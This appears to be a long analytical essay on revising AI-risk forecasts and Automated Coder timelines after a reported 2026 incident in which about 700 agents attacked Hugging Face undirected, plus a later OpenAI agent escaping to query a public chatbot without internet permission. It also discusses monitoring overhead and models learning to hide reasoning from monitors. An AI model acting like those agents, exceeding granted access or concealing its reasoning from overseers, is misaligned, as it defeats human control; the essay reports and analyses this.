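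The institute published new figures that month, but they came from AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that regularly collects forecasts from four leading language models and reports the median. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

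| Event | AIRO, 10 September | LEAP experts, May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The rise from 2% to 6% may not be an effect of the breach, which happened between the two dates, because the respondents also changed, from human experts to language models, and the questions were only similar. AIRO has no figure from before July that would separate these causes. The models also disagreed with one another by more than the size of the rise. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, less than the human experts, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

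The models' higher risk estimates seem to come almost entirely from AI. Subtracting the AI row from the any-cause row for 2050 leaves about 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for LEAP, though subtracting medians is only approximate. The difference could be a reaction to the breach, but it is equally consistent with the models having always rated AI risk higher than the experts do.

AIRO should be more useful for the next incident, since it will have readings from before and after. But the institute picks the four models by their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so newer models will replace them. If the four forecasts are 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, the median is 6%. Replacing the model with the lowest forecast with a new one that answers 7% raises the median to 6.75%, even if there has been no news. Following each model that stays in the group is therefore safer than following the median.

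The dashboard also shows how much the models' risk forecasts depend on capability. Each model forecast the top score on Epoch AI's index for March 2027, then forecast risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own range. Under that assumption, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. An incident that led the models to forecast faster progress could therefore raise AIRO's risk figures even if it provided no evidence about propensity.

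### Markets that depend on an incident

Some prediction markets and surveys collect conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a new AI law if a serious agent incident happens next year. In a betting market, traders usually get their money back if the condition isn't met. The difference between this price and the price of the same bet conditional on no incident isn't a reliable measure of the incident's effect, because it can be large even when the effect is zero.

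Suppose AI progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that once we know which, an incident doesn't change the chance of a law.

| AI progress | Chance of an incident | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 50% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% |

The chance of a law given an incident is then:

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.17 / 0.40 = 42.5%

Without an incident, the same method gives 30%. Perfectly informed traders would produce this 12.5-point gap even though incidents don't cause laws in this example. An incident is a sign of fast progress, and fast progress makes a law more likely.

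This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict whether a law will pass. After an incident, 42.5% is the right forecast, whatever the cause. But it would be a mistake for a campaigner to conclude from that figure that publicising incidents will speed up legislation, or for a historian to use it to credit the incident with the law.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November, leaves open whether AI forecasters can do better. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models at the time did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought current models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how the models compared with an ordinary clever person.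 The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

Alexander also describes a way to infer causes from conditional forecasts. A forecaster could include the other factors that matter, such as the speed of AI progress, and compare cases that differ only in whether an incident happened. In the example above, when progress is fast, the chance of a law is 50% with or without an incident, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI.

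However, the factors have to be settled before the incident. If the forecaster also held public alarm constant, the comparison would leave out one of the main ways an incident could lead to a law. Adding more combinations also doesn't account for a factor that nobody thought to include.

Nobody can check such an answer in the real world, because nobody can rerun 2026 without the breach. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the effect with what an AI forecaster predicted. Alexander accepts that the game is easier to forecast than the world, but hopes it will show how much accuracy AI forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones.

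## Combining the updates into a new timeline

An incident can make AI look more capable and still push back the expected date of a milestone, because it may also raise the chance that governments slow development. To see which effect is larger, a forecaster can estimate the milestone's chances with and without a binding slowdown, then average the two.

### The calculation and its break-even point

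The starting point is a timeline without policy delay, such as the August update gives. For a milestone and a deadline, let:

- F be the chance of meeting the deadline without a binding slowdown
- G be the chance of meeting it with one
- s be the chance of a binding slowdown that starts early enough to matter

The overall forecast is then:

P = (1 − s) × F + s × G

This example uses illustrative numbers for the Automated Coder and a deadline of the end of 2028. Before the incident, F is 50%, G is 20% and s is 5%. Afterwards, F is 52% and s is 15%.

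- before: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 48.5%
- after: 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 47.2%

The forecast moves later even though capability looks stronger, because the higher chance of a slowdown subtracts 3.2 points, while the capability update adds only 1.9.

The direction reverses at the value of s that leaves the forecast where it started:

break-even s = (new F − old P) / (new F − G) = (0.52 − 0.485) / (0.52 − 0.20) = 10.9%

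If the new chance of a slowdown is below about 11%, the forecast moves earlier, so a forecaster who can't choose between 3% and 8% still knows which way to move it.

The break-even point depends on how much the forecaster learned about capability from the incident. Suppose they put the milestone's chance of arriving at 18% per year around 2028, or 1.5 percentage points per month. F then rises by 1.5 points for each month the incident takes off their timeline.

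| Capability update | New F | Break-even chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days earlier | 50.5% | 6.6% |
| 5 weeks earlier | 51.7% | 10.1% |
| 40 days earlier (the example above) | 52% | 10.9% |
| 4 months earlier | 56% | 20.8% |

The first two rows apply to someone who had read the evaluations before the Hugging Face breach. For them, even a small rise in the chance of a slowdown can cancel the capability update. The earlier policy forecasts put a mandatory slowdown at 2% by December 2027 and 10% by December 2029, which suggests about 6% by the end of 2028. That is just below the first break-even point in the table and further below the others. The 15% in the example would suit someone who expects Washington to react much more strongly.

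The formula also treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI is moving, but governments would probably be more likely to act if the milestone looked close. Suppose a slowdown is 20% likely in the 52% of cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive in time, and 10% likely in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still about 15%, but the forecast drops from 47.2% to 45.6%, because more of the slowdowns happen in cases where the milestone would otherwise have arrived in time.

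### How misbehaving agents slow research

Propensity has no symbol of its own in the formula, but it affects s because misbehaviour alarms officials. It also affects how much companies delay development, even if no government acts. The timeline without policy delay leaves out these company delays, so the forecaster has to subtract them from F before averaging.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the best evidence on this question, suggests that researchers did not give agents less work after the breach, though distrust might have led them to. In mid-August, about four weeks after the breach, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

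Those figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much they trust them, and OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Use might have risen even faster without the breach. Agents also still needed a lot of supervision, with someone stepping in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a forecaster who expected researchers to abandon agents after the breach would have been wrong.

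An earlier case fits the same pattern. OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored researchers' access under monitoring.

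The evidence that companies pause training is firmer. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the breach, then stopped again in September. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that an agent working on an information-search task had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it had no permission to use the internet. This time OpenAI halted all use of its most capable models, not just one stage of training. It resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

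The length of the second halt depends on when the escape happened, which is disputed. KSL, carrying a Reuters story, dates it to 2 September, while Kahn gives 20 September. Kahn was writing within a week of the later date and described the escape as happening the previous weekend, so 20 September is more likely. If so, the second halt lasted at most 11 days, and OpenAI lost no more than about 25 days to the two pauses combined. A forecaster who expects further pauses to take 25 days a year should push back an OpenAI milestone two years away by about seven weeks.

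A pause in one kind of work also frees computing power for another. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because tests suggested critical hacking ability. The next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used a further 59.2% less computing power. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. After the shutdown on 20 July, by contrast, training computation fell sharply across the board, and most of the Astra runs over the next two weeks were tests of the new security.

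Security work can delay research after training resumes. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If those models account for half of a company's computing, the same research needs 10% more computing power. A company whose computing power triples every year would make up the difference in about a month. The delay happens only once, because the company's computing power keeps growing at the same rate afterwards.

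Delays at one company affect the milestone only if that company would have reached it first. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown. If OpenAI had a 40% chance of being first, the 39 days delay the expected date by at most 16 days, and the month lost to monitoring delays it by at most another 13. Not all of this delay is due to the breach. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's rules had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached the critical level, so Astra would have caused some delay even without the breach.

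### What could speed development up

Rivals have a reason to keep going when one company pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its guardrails prevent behaviour that might call for a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. ThePrint adds that Anthropic had pulled ahead in AI coding and was reporting higher annualised revenue, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long pause would have been expensive for OpenAI, and it released Astra on 3 September.

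In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that a company leaving the race might even speed up AI development by concentrating talent and computing power in the leading project. No company has left, so this is a guess. The shift of computing power away from Astra is evidence of a similar effect, but only within one company.

Military interest is harder to assess. Astral Codex Ten summarises a scenario in which one country tries to stay ahead in AI by hacking a rival's data centres. Agents that can break into a company without human direction would be useful for that, so the breach gave armed forces a reason to want them. But a motive isn't evidence that any government spent more, and agents built for hacking might contribute little to an Automated Coder.

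An incident that shows what AI can do may also attract money. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million to help the site's users build cyber defences with AI models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Fear of AI hacking can therefore increase demand for AI. But this is only one request, and money for defence doesn't necessarily pay for larger training runs.

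Because there are no measurements of military or investor effects, it seems best to leave them out of the central estimate and widen the range instead. The forecaster also doesn't need to add a separate adjustment for rivalry if they have already shortened OpenAI's delays to allow for other companies getting there first.

### Why the date and the danger can move separately

A timeline estimates when a milestone will arrive, but the harm from that milestone also depends on how well people can control the systems by then. If P is the chance that the milestone arrives by the deadline, and h is the chance of a specified catastrophe if it does, the risk from the milestone is P × h.

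Suppose h was 10% before the incident, so the risk was 48.5% × 10%, or 4.9%. In the worked example, the incident lowers P from 48.5% to 47.2%. If the forecaster now thinks agents are harder to control and raises h to 12%, the risk rises to 5.7%. If they instead lower h to 8% because they expect the warning to make companies take more care, the risk falls to 3.8%. The timeline is the same in both cases. Harm that happens before the milestone, or without it, needs a separate forecast.

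The September escape should affect h much more than P. It delayed one company by at most 11 days, but it was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI reported after announcing new safeguards on 18 August. In October, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. The escape and the vulnerabilities are both reasons to doubt that the safeguards worked as well as OpenAI had hoped.

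There are also reasons to lower h. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved its review methods using what it learned from the incident. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the planned fixes, so the evidence that they work comes mainly from OpenAI.

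Detected incidents could become rarer even as the risk grows. A company that punished its models whenever a monitor saw bad thoughts in their written reasoning might teach them to hide those thoughts. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning.

Delay can raise or lower h. If every company slows down, they all have more time for safety research. If only the most careful company pauses, a less careful one could end up in the lead, and the milestone would arrive slightly later but be more dangerous.

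### The procedure

| Step | What to write down | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover the old forecast | F, G, s and the risk forecast from the day before the news | Starting from a number that the news has already changed |
| 2. Set out the facts | What happened, when, when it became public and who established it | Treating each new disclosure as a new incident |
| 3. Update capability | Skills that no earlier test had shown, converted into days or months | Counting the damage as skill |
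| 4. Update propensity | Likely causes, and the number of agents that had the chance to misbehave | Turning a count of incidents into a rate |
| 5. Estimate company delays | Length of any pause, less work moved elsewhere and the chance that a rival arrives first | Calling one company's pause a slowdown of the whole industry |
| 6. Update policy | The new chance of a binding slowdown that starts before the deadline | Counting letters, hearings and pledges as restrictions |
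| 7. Combine | New P, and the break-even value of s | Subtracting policy delay from a forecast that already includes it |
| 8. Update risk separately | The harm, the deadline, and the old and new probabilities | Assuming that a later date means less danger |
| 9. Set review dates | Dates, and the findings that would change each number | Waiting for the next frightening headline |

The record below applies these steps to the Hugging Face breach as of 5 December 2026, for a forecaster who had followed the published evaluations. Its probabilities are illustrative. The September escape needs a separate record.

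| Entry | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the Automated Coder arrive by the end of 2028? |
| Forecast on 15 July 2026 | F = 50%, G = 20%, s = 5%, so P = 48.5% |
| Event | 9–13 July; about 700 agents joined an attack that no human directed |
| Disclosure | Victim's notice on 16 July; OpenAI's admission on 21 July; full reports on 26 August |
| New evidence on capability | Coordination among separately launched agents, and a stronger unreleased model: 3 weeks earlier |
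| Evidence on propensity | Chance that a tendency shared by all leading companies was the main cause: 20% before, 45% after |
| Company delays | Up to 29 days, about half of them due to the breach: 2 weeks later |
| New F | One week earlier on balance, so 50.3% |
| New s | 6% |
| New P | 0.94 × 0.503 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 48.5% |
| Risk that agents' own actions cause mass harm by the end of 2028 | 2% before, 2.4% after |
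| Updates so far | Provisional on 22 July; replaced on 27 August; policy figures revised on 5 December |

The overall forecast is unchanged, partly by luck. If OpenAI's delays had no effect on the milestone, P would be 49.1%, and if s were 10% instead of 6%, P would be 47.3%. Either change is equivalent to a shift of less than a month. The risk figure rises by a fifth because the forecaster gives past agent misbehaviour the weight of four earlier incidents, as in the a = 4 case. Someone who had less evidence before the breach should raise the risk figure further.

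Several review dates are already known. The accord companies' deadlines for auditors and minimum standards fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. If the companies miss both, the forecaster should expect less from voluntary safeguards and reconsider the risk figure. If the three-month delay seen in 2026 still holds, most of the autumn's incidents should be public by early March. Kokotajlo tentatively plans to update his timelines every quarter, and each update is a convenient time to check F against new capability data. If Congress still has no bill close to passing on 16 July 2027, a year after the first notice, the forecaster should lower s.
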